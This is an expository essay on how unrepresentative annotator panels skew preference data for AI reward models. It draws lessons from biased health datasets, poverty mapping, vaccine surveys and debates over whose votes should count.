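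The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Data from another 100,000 Black patients would have made its cost predictions more precise but left the bias in place, because it would still have been predicting how little the health system spent on them. When the researchers and the manufacturer instead trained a version to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

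Preference data can have the same fault, which researchers call proxy-label bias. A developer wants to know which reply would help a grieving woman, but records which reply an annotator picks after a brief look. If the instructions tell annotators to favour a "professional" tone, even devout annotators may vote against the prayer. Recruiting more of them would make the data larger and more diverse, but it would still record what people consider professional rather than what would help her.

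Dataset standards try to address both problems. In *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications*, Arora, Alderman and colleagues (2023) did the groundwork for STANDING Together, an initiative to set standards for diversity in health data. They distinguish people who are absent from a dataset from people who are present under the wrong label, for instance because a form offers only "mixed" or "other" for their ethnicity. They also warn that a dataset can match the census exactly and still mislead, because if doctors misdiagnosed one group more often than others, the model would learn those mistakes.

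STANDING Together's final recommendations, published in December 2024, contain 18 items on documenting datasets and 11 on using them. The emphasis on documentation suits a field that often fails to record basic information. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* reviewed 390 clinical AI studies and found that 84% gave no ethnic breakdown, though the figure was 44% for studies based in the United States. Such standards don't add patients to a dataset, but they let a hospital see when a model's training data includes no patients like its own.

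### Countries without poverty surveys

Development statistics can leave out whole countries. Governments and aid agencies measure poverty mainly through household surveys, in which interviewers ask a sample of families what they consume or earn. *Data Deprivation* (Serajuddin, Uematsu and colleagues, 2015) examined 155 countries for which the World Bank monitors poverty. Between 2002 and 2011, 29 of them had no poverty estimate and 28 had only one. In those 57 countries, the surveys could not show whether poverty had risen or fallen over the decade.

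Such gaps have causes besides low income. A survey requires a working statistical office, safe roads, money and a government willing to publish the results. India had a long tradition of household surveys but released no official consumption survey between its 2011–12 and 2022–23 rounds, because the government withheld the 2017–18 results.

Economists used models to fill India's data gap, and their estimates differed widely. *Pandemic, Poverty, and Inequality* (Bhalla, Bhasin and Virmani, 2022) estimated that 0.8% of the population lived in extreme poverty in 2019. It carried the last official survey forward using national growth figures and allowed for government food aid. *Poverty in India Has Declined over the Last Decade But Not As Much As Previously Thought* (Sinha Roy and van der Weide, 2022) adjusted a private survey to resemble the official ones and arrived at 10.2% for the same year.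 The difference is roughly 130 million people. Both papers used the same poverty line, so the difference came from the data and assumptions they used in place of the missing survey.

Many poorer countries depend on outsiders for their surveys. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which the American aid agency USAID funded from 1984, have covered about 90 countries. They provide figures on births, child deaths, nutrition and household possessions, and in some countries they are the main source. In February 2025 the US government terminated the programme as part of its cuts to foreign aid, which interrupted surveys already under way. Later that year, the Gates Foundation provided interim funding to finish some of them, but such emergency funding doesn't guarantee the later surveys needed to track trends.

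### Maps that fill the gaps

Satellite images and phone records cover places that interviewers have not reached, so researchers use them to estimate poverty there. Jean, Burke and colleagues developed an influential method in *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* (2016). They trained a model to predict from daytime images how bright a place is at night, which taught it to recognize features such as roads and roofs. They then used survey data to relate these features to household wealth and consumption. In five African countries, their models explained up to 75% of the variation in local economic outcomes.

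*Microestimates of wealth for all low- and middle-income countries* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2022) later extended the method to 135 countries, using survey data from 56 of them for training. Its estimates for the other 79 rely on relationships learned from those 56. If a metal roof signals wealth in the surveyed countries but is ordinary in an unsurveyed one, the map will overstate the second country's wealth. The training data came from the DHS, so ending those surveys would also make it harder to update such maps or notice their errors.

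Even a well-fitted map tends to understate extremes. If it explains a share R² of the variation in wealth, and its predictions are the best-fitting linear ones, then

average predicted gap from the mean = R² × true gap from the mean

With an R² of 0.6, districts where people consume $1.50 a day less than the national average will appear, on average, only 90 cents below it. Rich districts will also look poorer than they are, but the poorest districts may lose aid as a result.

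A satellite-based poverty map can also achieve high overall accuracy largely by distinguishing cities from farmland, because cities look different and are usually richer. The same map may rank villages poorly against one another. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, examined ten countries and found that errors differed systematically between urban and rural areas, which could misdirect programmes that rely on the maps.

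An imperfect estimate may still be better than the available alternatives. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo used phone records to help decide who should receive cash. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) found that this approach wrongly excluded 4 to 21% fewer eligible people than the government's options for choosing recipients by area. But it would have excluded 9 to 35% more than methods based on a complete register of households, which Togo did not have. The phone model was a reasonable stopgap, though it could not assess people who had no phone.

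### What carries over to preference data

In both fields, data accumulates where there is money and where an institution already collects it, so dividing countries into rich and poor, or Western and non-Western, misses much of the problem. China leads Chen and colleagues' list, and most American states are missing from Kaushal's. Annotators recruited online in a new country may likewise be mostly its better-off residents.

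A model's failures on a small group are hard to see in its average accuracy. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases from a majority group, which makes up 95% of the test set, and in 60% of the remaining cases. Its overall accuracy is 88.5%, only 1.5 points lower than if it were right 90% of the time for both groups. A reward model's average agreement with annotators could hide an equally large failure.

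Breaking average accuracy down by group helps, but it still hides differences within each group. In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) calculated the accuracy of genetic scores for individuals and found that it fell steadily with genetic distance from the people in the training data. Among people of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower for the most distant tenth than for the closest tenth. It was about the same for that most distant tenth as for the closest tenth of Hispanic and Latino people, so a person's group label is less informative about accuracy than their distance from the training data. The correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and distance is partly built in, because their formula for individual accuracy depends heavily on genetic distance. But accuracy fell in the same way in simulations, where they knew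 the true genetic values.

"African" is an especially poor label for this purpose. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* reports that the scores' accuracy varies as much between African ancestries as between the ancestries of different continents outside Africa. A preference dataset with a single quota for Africa would have the same problem, since a developer would learn little about the preferences of farmers in Ethiopia from a hundred English speakers in Lagos.

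Finally, a model used to fill a gap in data applies what it learned from places that have data. Using a language model to judge Hausa replies is like mapping poverty in an unsurveyed country with a model trained elsewhere. Where Hausa speakers' preferences differ from those the language model learned in English, its labels will probably lean towards the English pattern. Mapmakers can send interviewers to a few villages to see how far off their estimates were, and developers could similarly ask some Hausa speakers to judge a sample of the same replies.

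### Where the comparison fails

Such a check would test whether the judging model predicts Hausa speakers' choices, but not whether the assistant ought to follow those choices. In medicine, the same check usually answers both questions. If a biopsy finds melanoma, the model that classified the lesion as harmless was wrong, however many people agreed with that classification. But no test could establish whether the devout or the secular annotators were right about the prayer.

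Developers can still measure some outcomes, such as whether the grieving woman found the reply comforting or whether members of a group prefer a model trained on their own votes. These tests show whom an assistant serves well. But if one version comforts devout mourners and another comforts secular ones, the results cannot determine which group should get its way when everyone must use the same version.

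Extra data also has different effects in medicine and in preference modelling. Adding images of melanoma on dark skin need not make a model worse at finding it on pale skin, because the model can learn both. People also share much of the underlying biology. Martin and colleagues cite evidence that schizophrenia has a nearly identical genetic basis in East Asians and Europeans, with a correlation of 0.98, so including the missing participants would help to reveal facts that hold for almost everyone. More preference data can help in the same way when people want the same thing and the sample is just too small or carelessly collected. But when two groups want opposite answers from a single reward model, more votes make the disagreement clearer without resolving it.

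This contrast has limits, because medicine and development also involve choices that measurement can't settle. The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs accurately, but cost was the wrong thing to predict. In June 2025, the World Bank raised its line for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, partly to reflect new price data and partly because poor countries had raised their own standards. Many people became poor by the new definition without losing any income. Still, once experts in these fields agree on a target, they can check predictions against it. Developers of language models have to decide whose preferences count before they can define an error.

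## What corrective sampling can achieve

A developer that has decided whose preferences count can compare those people with its annotators and try to correct any mismatch. Corrective sampling means recruiting, allocating or weighting respondents, prompts or candidate responses to offset a known skew. Collecting more data in the same way does not offset the skew.

### Why volume does not cure selection

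Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for how far a sample's average lies from the population's:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the sample includes that person, f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of people's answers (not the logistic function used earlier). Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. If people who prefer one answer are slightly more willing to take part, ρ moves away from zero, and only a sample covering much of the population can compensate for this.

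Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for reported support for Donald Trump in a large 2016 election survey, which means that Trump's voters were slightly less likely to appear in the data. A flawed sample containing a fraction f of the population is about as accurate as a random sample of f / ((1 − f) · ρ²) people. With this ρ, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are only as accurate as a random sample of about 400 (0.0101 / 0.000025 = 404).

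Researchers can rarely calculate ρ because they don't know the true average. They could for COVID-19 vaccination because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted first doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that count. By mid-May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave by 14 points, and an Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people by 4.2 points. In April, a week of responses to the Facebook survey gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. The CDC's count was imperfect, but large gaps remained when the researchers allowed for errors of 5% and 10% in it.

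Extra responses needn't make the average worse, although Bradley and colleagues write that small biases are "compounded" as a sample grows. If secular people are always twice as likely as religious people to become annotators, the mix and the resulting error stay the same however many the developer hires. Only the margin of error around the wrong answer shrinks. A 2021 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *unrepresentative big surveys*, likewise explains the paradox as the result of error bars that count only sampling error.

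In the grief example, the all-secular panel showed 90% support for a reply that 60% of users would choose. With 100 annotators, the usual margin of error is about 6 points either way. With 10,000 it is 0.6 points, so the developer would be far more confident in a figure that is still 30 points too high. An estimate from either panel is about as accurate as one from three users picked at random.

Small surveys aren't automatically better. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the CDC's figure. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that in India, a survey with 25,000 responses had an effective sample size of 2, and a designed survey of 2,700 people had one of only 9. Axios-Ipsos did well because it recruited by postal address and gave tablets and internet access to panel members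 who had none at home.

### Weighting the people who took part

Weighting can offset a skew only in traits the developer has recorded. Suppose a population splits evenly into two groups, and the sample has 900 people from one and 100 from the other. Each person in the larger group gets a weight of 500/900, or about 0.56, and each person in the smaller group gets 500/100, or 5. When training a reward model, the developer multiplies each comparison's loss by the annotator's weight.

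With 900 secular and 100 religious annotators who vote as their groups do, the raw data show 84% support for the secular reply. The weighted figure is 60%, which is correct. But half of the result now rests on 100 people, so it is less precise than a result from 1,000 people normally would be. The standard measure of this loss is

effective sample size = n / (1 + CV²)

where n is the number of people and CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In this case CV² is 1.78, and the effective sample size is 360. The developer could have got the same precision from 180 people in each group.

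Researchers can also use the formula to decide whom to recruit next. Adding 100 religious annotators would raise the effective sample size from 360 to 655, while adding 100 secular ones would raise it only to 364.

Weighting assumes that the people present in a group resemble the people missing from it. For example, an online platform might attract mostly less observant believers. If 50% of them preferred the secular reply, compared with 30% of believers in general, the weighted result would be 70%, still 10 points too high. Weighting also cannot represent a group that is missing from the sample. In an example from Sarig and colleagues, no amount of information about respondents in the United States would make them represent Canadians.

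The vaccine surveys show how much error can remain after weighting. People with a high school education or less make up 39% of American adults but were only 14% of the Census Bureau's respondents in March 2021. The bureau weighted them up to 39%, and also weighted by race, age and sex, yet its estimate of vaccination in May was still off by 14 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that partisanship and rural residence affected both vaccination and willingness to respond. The bureau couldn't weight by party because it isn't allowed to ask respondents about their party.

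They also reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos poll using only age and gender, to imitate the Facebook survey's cruder method. The poll's error rose by one point, to about 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at that time. How Axios-Ipsos recruited people therefore mattered much more than how it weighted them. A developer that hires through a single platform and then weights by age and gender is closer to the Facebook survey than to Axios-Ipsos.

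### How much data a small group needs

A developer that is still collecting data can choose how many comparisons to take from each group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's error as

a · n_g^(−p) + b · n^(−q) + d

where n_g is the amount of data from the group, n is the total amount, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The first term is the error that only the group's own data can reduce. The second falls with anybody's data, and d never goes away. If p is the same for every group, the average error across the population is lowest when each group's share of the data is proportional to

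(γ · a)^(1/(1 + p))

where γ is the group's share of the population. The exponent is below 1, so small groups should get more than their population share unless their own data matter unusually little. With p = 1 and equal values of a, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the data, and one that makes up 1% should supply 9%. This is the best allocation for *average* accuracy, before anyone adds a concern for fairness. The first few hundred examples from a group teach a model more than the last few hundred from everyone else.

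The recommended boost is smaller with more realistic values of p. Rolf and colleagues fitted the model to five datasets, including photographs, skin lesions and book reviews, and found values of p from about 0.02 to 0.54. The 10% group should supply 19% of the data at p = 0.5 and 14% at p = 0.2.

In their experiments, overall error barely changed over a wide range of allocations, while the error for each group changed considerably. A developer can therefore often give a small group much more data with little effect on overall error. But overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% of the photographs, or when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20% of the skin images. Weighting helped most when a group was very scarce, but it helped less than a good allocation would have, and it made the results worse on the book reviews.

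Rolf and colleagues suggest using a small pilot sample to decide how much data to collect from each group. They tested this on book reviews from two genres, with a pilot of 2,500 reviews from each. The chosen allocations lowered the error for the worse-off genre without raising the average error. But across ten repeats, the recommended share of one genre in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A pilot of this size can show that a group needs more data, but not exactly how much.

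None of these datasets contain preference data. Where groups disagree, raising one group from 10% to 25% of the data would also raise its influence over a single reward model. A developer that wants more precise estimates for a small group without giving it extra influence can recruit the larger share and then weight it back down. With 1,000 annotators, the weights would be 0.4 for the small group and 1.2 for everyone else, and the effective sample size would drop modestly, to 893. The developer would have 250 people from the small group instead of 100, enough to check how well the model serves them.

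More data from an under-represented group does not always help that group, contrary to a common assumption. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) finds that the effect depends on how distinctly a model represents the groups internally. If that holds for reward models, adding Hausa comparisons could improve scores for Hausa replies without much effect on English ones, because the model can distinguish the two languages. The model has no such way to separate a devout annotator's vote from a secular one's on the same English prompt.

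### What a broader panel changes

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate the effect of recruitment. They drew panels of annotators at random. Some panels were representative of the United States or Britain and had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members, while others had 100 members who were all male, all White, or all aged 45 and over. Each panel chose the model it rated highest on average out of 21. The researchers then measured how well that model suited other people by the average rating they gave it and how often they picked it when it was among the models they saw.

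Larger representative panels did better than smaller ones, partly because small panels can miss whole groups by chance. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a random panel of ten has a 35% chance of including none of its members, while a panel of 100 almost always includes some.

Narrow panels tended to choose models that suited outsiders less well. In the American sample, all-male panels did worse than representative panels of the same size even for the population as a whole. All-White panels, by contrast, seemed to do slightly better than representative panels for the whole population, but worse for people who weren't White. A developer that checked only average satisfaction would have concluded that the all-White panel was better.

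One plausible reason is that the majority dominates the average, so a panel drawn only from the majority estimates the majority's preferences with less noise. The experiment can't confirm this. It sampled roughly 300 people per country, a minority of whom were not White, and the panels chose between finished models instead of training one. With only 21 models to choose from, two quite different panels could also easily pick the same one.

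Using one model for everyone limits what better recruitment can achieve, because no panel could have pleased everyone. The most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a person's first choice when it appeared with up to three others. That is well above the 25% expected from random picks among four, and people who chose another model may still have liked this one.

### Borrowing from other languages

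Collecting preferences in thousands of languages would be expensive, so developers hope that data in a few will improve a model's answers in the rest. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tested this on Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning in 23 languages. They trained it on 50,000 prompts with preference labels, either all in English or split equally among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained model's answers with the original's in languages absent from the preference data.

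With an online method, which scores new answers during training as RLHF does, the English-only model won 46.3% of comparisons in languages absent from the preference data and lost 39.3%, with the rest tied. The five-language model won 54.9% and lost 35.5%. Spreading the same number of prompts over all 23 languages did not improve results further on average. With DPO, the preference data barely helped absent languages. Even after training on five languages, the model won 43.3% and lost 39.5%.

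These results concern the quality of answers, not whose values they express. A reward model supplied the labels, and the test prompts left out anything specific to a culture or place. The model may also have learned something quite narrow. In each non-English pair, one answer was written in the language and the other was translated from English, and the translated answer lost 91% of the time. The five-language data therefore mostly taught the model to avoid sounding translated, which English-only data could not teach. That is useful to Turkish speakers, but it does not teach the model how they want an assistant to console someone.

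Later work suggests that transfer is weakest for languages with little data, which need it most. *Relic* (2025) reports that reward models trained on widely used languages are often unreliable for Indian languages with little data. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in many languages, found strong transfer between languages with moderate or large amounts of data. For Swahili and Telugu, transfer was less effective and training in the language itself brought larger gains. English was often not the best language to transfer from. For two of the models, training in Bengali improved results in Chinese more than training in any other foreign language did.

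*MET* (2026), which trained models on moral reasoning in several languages, found little support for the idea that annotators from a culturally similar country can stand in for missing ones on questions of values. Korean and Hindi share a word order, and training in either improved results in the other by 2.1 points. Korean and Chinese cultures share a Confucian heritage, yet training in Chinese improved Korean results by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean made Chinese results slightly worse. Differences this small could be partly noise, but the 9.8-point gain in Korean from training in Korean itself is much harder to dismiss.

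### Adapting a reward model to one country

Another way to use a small amount of local data is to adjust a general reward model for each country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, using each country's PRISM ratings. The method drops many of the pairs on which the general model already agrees with the country's participants. It then gives less weight to pairs on which the two disagree strongly, treating these as more likely to be errors or extreme views.

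The method raised the average accuracy of an older, small reward model from OpenAssistant from 58.6% to 63.4%, while ordinary training on all of a country's data raised it to 62.1%. For Tülu 3, a newer and larger reward model, the best version of the method raised accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.0%. Tülu 3 started out almost as accurate as the older model was after local training.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement is specific to each country. The older model may mainly have learned what people like about PRISM's short chatbot answers, which it could have learned from any country's participants. The main comparisons don't include a model trained on a different country's data, which would have distinguished the two explanations. On pairs where a country's participants had disagreed with the original model, the older model still gave its original judgment 71% of the time after the full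 method and 73% after ordinary training. The adjustment changed surprisingly little, even though some of the participants' votes are noise and a perfect model wouldn't match them all.

Giving less weight to strong disagreements is also risky. It protects the model from careless or hateful votes, but a community's most distinctive preferences are by definition the ones a general model finds most surprising. If a general model scored prayers in condolence messages very low, this method would discount devout annotators' votes for them. Oh and colleagues note other limits: a country is not a single culture, and all the data are in English, even for Chile and Mexico.

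Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, use up to 500 labelled pairs of answers to label about 50,000 more. They record a language model's internal activations as it processes each answer in the labelled pairs, then train a simple classifier (a linear probe) on those activations to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Models trained on the probe's labels beat models trained directly on the original pairs.

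These training tests used mainstream datasets such as HH, so they don't establish that the method works for an under-served group. The researchers did examine activations for PRISM, and found that base models separated its preferred and rejected answers better than the aligned versions did. They take this as a sign that aligned models are poor judges for people outside the mainstream. However well the probe works, the 50,000 labels reflect only the opinions of the people who labelled the first 500 pairs, so anything unusual about those people's opinions will be reproduced in a dataset 100 times larger.

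### Simulated respondents

A developer could also skip recruitment and ask a language model to answer as, say, a 60-year-old Muslim woman in rural Indonesia. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested how well this works. They gave four models the demographic details of real respondents to two surveys, one on American social attitudes and one on values in 63 countries, and asked for each person's answers. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama.

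As a baseline, the researchers built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On American attitudes, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and no model did better. On values around the world, it was right 38.8% of the time, compared with 17.0 to 24.9% for models that gave a single answer.

The second result understates the models' accuracy, because some questions had ten possible answers and only an exact match counted. On questions with ordered answers, the best model missed by 1.83 points on average, compared with 1.74 for the table. The models also reproduced the overall spread of answers fairly well when asked for a probability for each option. So a simulated panel may give a reasonable first estimate of a national average.

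The models' answers are much less useful for finding out how groups differ. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% and 60 to 69%. The models' answers exaggerated differences between groups by a factor of two to four, and those from larger models were at least as stereotyped as those from the smallest. A preference dataset built from such answers would exaggerate differences too, for example by including religious people who always want a prayer and secular people who never do.

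The lookup table needs real answers from people like the respondent. A data desert has none, so a developer can't use the table or check whether the simulation is any good. Chen and colleagues tested only prompts with demographic details, so models given richer descriptions of a person, or trained on real survey answers, might do better.

### Whether demographic groups matter enough

The small figures for real people raise an objection to most of these remedies. If politics explains only 1.5% of the variation in people's views of banks, recruiting by demographic group might seem a waste of money, since two people from the same group often disagree more than the groups do on average.

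A trait that predicts individuals badly can still shift an average. If two groups are equally large and half of all people prefer a given answer, the share of variation that group membership explains is the square of the gap between the groups' levels of support. A share of 10% corresponds to a gap of 32 points, with 66% support in one group and 34% in the other. The two groups would then have opposite majorities, even though membership leaves 90% of the variation unexplained. A share of 1.5% corresponds to about 56% support in one group and 44% in the other.

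In the Census Bureau's vaccination data, 39% of people with a high school education or less had received a dose, compared with 67% of those with a postgraduate degree. The figures for the four education groups imply that education explains only about 3% of the variation in who was vaccinated. Yet using the groups' shares of the weighted Facebook sample, instead of their true shares, raises estimated uptake by about 3 percentage points.

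Training can then enlarge a small gap. With β = 0.1, a 56–44 split becomes odds of about 11 to 1 in favour of the answer the panel's group prefers. A trait that explains 1.5% of the variation could therefore determine which answer nearly every user gets.

The objection is stronger as an argument about which traits to use. In the studies by Li and Zhang and their colleagues, religion mattered more than gender, and people disagreed more within countries than between them. A panel balanced on age and gender could therefore miss the differences that matter for condolence messages, and adding four more countries might improve it less than adding churchgoers at home. A developer would do better to run a pilot with many background questions, find which traits predict votes on the subject, and recruit by those.

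Because most of the variation in preferences lies within groups, a developer shouldn't use demographics to guess what an individual wants. An assistant that offered prayers to everyone from a religious country, for example, would often be wrong. Asking the user would work better.

### Costs and the choice of remedy

Published costs are patchy, but they suggest that broader recruitment is cheap compared with the rest of a large company's spending on training. At PRISM's rate of about £10.50 per session, paying all 1,500 participants would cost about £16,000, before platform fees and staff time. At the same rate, the extra 100 religious annotators who would raise the effective sample size from 360 to 655 would cost about £1,050. Recruiting people outside the usual platforms will cost more. But even at ten times the price, £1,050 would pay for ten religious annotators and raise the effective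 sample size to 392. Spending the same money on 100 more secular annotators at the original rate would raise it to 364.

At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human judgment, 50,000 comparisons in one language would cost at least $50,000, whereas a model could label them for less than $500. Checking the model's labels against a few hundred human judgments would cost about as much as the labels. Weighting costs almost nothing, but in the example of 900 and 100 people it reduced the sample's precision by nearly two thirds.

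| What is scarce | Remedy to try first | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A group with some annotators | Recruit more of them, then weight to the intended share | Those who join may differ from those who don't |
| A group with no annotators | A new recruitment channel, such as postal addresses or local organizations | Cost; weighting cannot help |
| A language | Data in several other languages for general quality, plus local judgments on tone and values | Transfer is weak for languages with little text |
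| A situation | Prompts that ask about it directly | Annotators may have no experience of it |
| A kind of answer | Negatively correlated sampling | The model may write a caricature |
| Agreement between groups | Separate reward models, or a rule such as MaxMin-RLHF | Better sampling measures the conflict but cannot settle it |

Whichever remedy a developer uses, it needs a way to check whether the remedy worked. Bradley and colleagues could expose the errors in the vaccine surveys only because the CDC had counted doses, but no official data exist on preferences such as how people like to be consoled. The nearest substitute is a small panel, recruited as carefully as the Axios-Ipsos one, whose votes the developer never uses for training. A random panel of 1,000 people would measure support for a reply to within about 3 percentage points. That is far too few people to train a large reward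 model, but enough to detect a 30-point error in one.

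## Whether feedback should mirror the population

A carefully recruited panel can show a developer that its annotators vote differently from the public. Whether that is a fault depends on the annotators' role. Coyne describes three possible roles: extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, supplying evidence about some question, or holding authority over the model's behaviour as representatives of the public.

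One of his examples is whether an assistant gives offence by quoting offensive words from popular music. Suppose a user asks about a song whose chorus contains a slur against a minority. One reply prints the word, and the other replaces most of its letters with asterisks. Suppose also that the minority makes up 5% of the population, and that 80% of its members object to the printed word, compared with 10% of everyone else. In a panel that mirrored the population perfectly, 13.5% of people would object.

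### What each role requires

If the annotators' job is to apply the designers' judgment to more cases, those percentages are irrelevant. The designers have a view about slurs in lyrics and need people who will apply it to thousands of other songs. Coyne argues that complaints about a lack of diversity are misplaced here, because people who think like the designers will do the job best. He puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They tested whether candidates agreed with them, which suited that aim but would have biased an opinion poll.

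Which annotators a developer needs depends on whether their feedback is evidence about opinions or facts. To learn what the community finds offensive, the developer needs a representative sample, or a few people who know the community's standards unusually well. Finding out whether the printed word does harm requires people who would notice the harm. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they are able to know, and concludes that a wide range of annotators matters more than a proportional one for judging harm. A panel of 20 with one member of the minority would be proportional, but the developer would learn little from it about how the slur affects that minority.

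When annotators have authority, the developer has a reason to act on their answer because of who they are, whether or not the answer is correct. Coyne compares such annotators to a "mini-legislature". A single annotator lacks this authority, but a group can have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions.

| Role | Who should judge | How to check the judgments | Is an unrepresentative panel a fault? |
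|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to decide as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own answers | No |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | See whether annotators agree | Only if it lacks people who would notice what others miss |
| Evidence about the community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of those views | Not by agreement, since the community may be divided | Usually |
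| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement | Yes |

Developers often leave annotators' roles unclear. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying whether to apply company policy, their own conscience or the standards of their community. Coyne suspects that such instructions explain some of the disagreement between annotators. He also warns that authority can't be combined with extension, because a developer who removes annotators for disagreeing takes away the independence that gave them authority.

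He recommends collecting separate data for different kinds of question. The company can decide on tone, since it owns the product and has a reputation to protect. Experts can judge drug doses, a poll can establish what the community finds offensive, and a representative body can decide whether the assistant should take sides in political controversies. This division is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do about the song. The poll shows that 13.5% of people object, but it doesn't determine whether that is enough to justify the asterisks.

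### Equal shares for users, or for everyone

The case for mirroring the population starts from equality. Gabriel (2020) notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that giving each person one vote treats people as equals, and that majority voting lets more of them live under rules they have endorsed. Voting can also make a decision legitimate, which matters more as AI systems begin to make decisions on a national or international scale.

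In the song case, a proportional vote would favor printing the slur in full. A defender of equal shares could answer that people's welfare should count equally, not their votes. If each person who objects loses more than 6.4 times what each of the others gains from seeing the word in full, using asterisks is better overall. But votes don't measure how much anyone gains or loses.

Equal shares also require a decision about who is in the population. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans that included people who don't use AI. About 6% of respondents used AI every day both at work and in private, and this group was disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated. Among people who used AI daily at work, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. The heaviest users supported government involvement in AI about as much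 as the country as a whole (74% against 71%). A developer who sampled only heavy users would therefore misjudge how much the public worries about job losses, but not how much it supports government involvement.

Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a global consultation run through AI platforms, because no government or broadcaster can reach as many people. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Its speed and reach are appealing, but such a consultation would leave out people who have stayed away from AI, and Anthropic's survey suggests they are more worried about it.

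No survey can reach people who are not yet born. Gabriel points out that a system aligned with the living would protect future people only as far as the living care about them, and that this concern probably fades for distant generations. He thinks it would be better to start from the principle that future people matter too. He also asks whether the interests of animals should count, a question that no sample of humans can settle by itself.

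### Extra weight for the people most at risk

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss a version of the song problem in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They write that if most annotators are insensitive to anti-semitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a system trained on their votes will almost certainly cause harm. One remedy is to select the annotators whom the harm would affect most. Another, for cases of serious disagreement, is to give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The justification can be moral, because these people have the most to lose, or practical, because they tend to know more about the harm.

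A little extra weight for the minority would not change the verdict on the song. Objections would reach 50% only if the minority had about 57% of the total weight, with each member's vote counting about 25 times as much as anyone else's. A developer who weights votes that heavily has in effect decided that the minority should settle the question, and needs a reason for doing so.

Giving everyone a veto, however, would let a few objectors block too many replies. If one person in a hundred objects to a typical reply, a panel of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one objector. A workable veto has to be limited to particular people on particular subjects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest one for copyright holders, even if most users would enjoy having a model write out copyrighted stories.

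Choosing which groups get extra weight is hard because members of the same group can disagree. Ali and colleagues found that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, so a developer might give women more say about toxicity. But women disagreed with one another as much as men did. Both groups scored 0.38 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings of a few women would therefore be a poor guide to what women in general find toxic.

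Strong feelings are not a reliable sign of harm either. Gabriel notes that people have preferences about how others live, including their sexuality, and that some preferences are malicious. Someone might be deeply offended by a reply that treats a gay couple like any other couple. If being offended were enough to give a person's feedback extra weight, that person would gain influence and the couple would lose some. Giving extra weight to people at risk therefore requires a standard of harm that does not come from the votes.

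### Expert judgment

For questions with a correct answer, feedback that mirrors the population can make a wrong answer more likely. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. So if a slur does harm that most people fail to notice, a larger representative panel is more likely to miss the harm.

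This is a strong argument for asking pharmacists about drug doses and treating members of the minority as experts on what the slur does to them. It is weaker where no independent standard exists. Coyne rules out treating feedback as evidence on questions where reasonable people persistently disagree and neither facts nor shared standards settle them.

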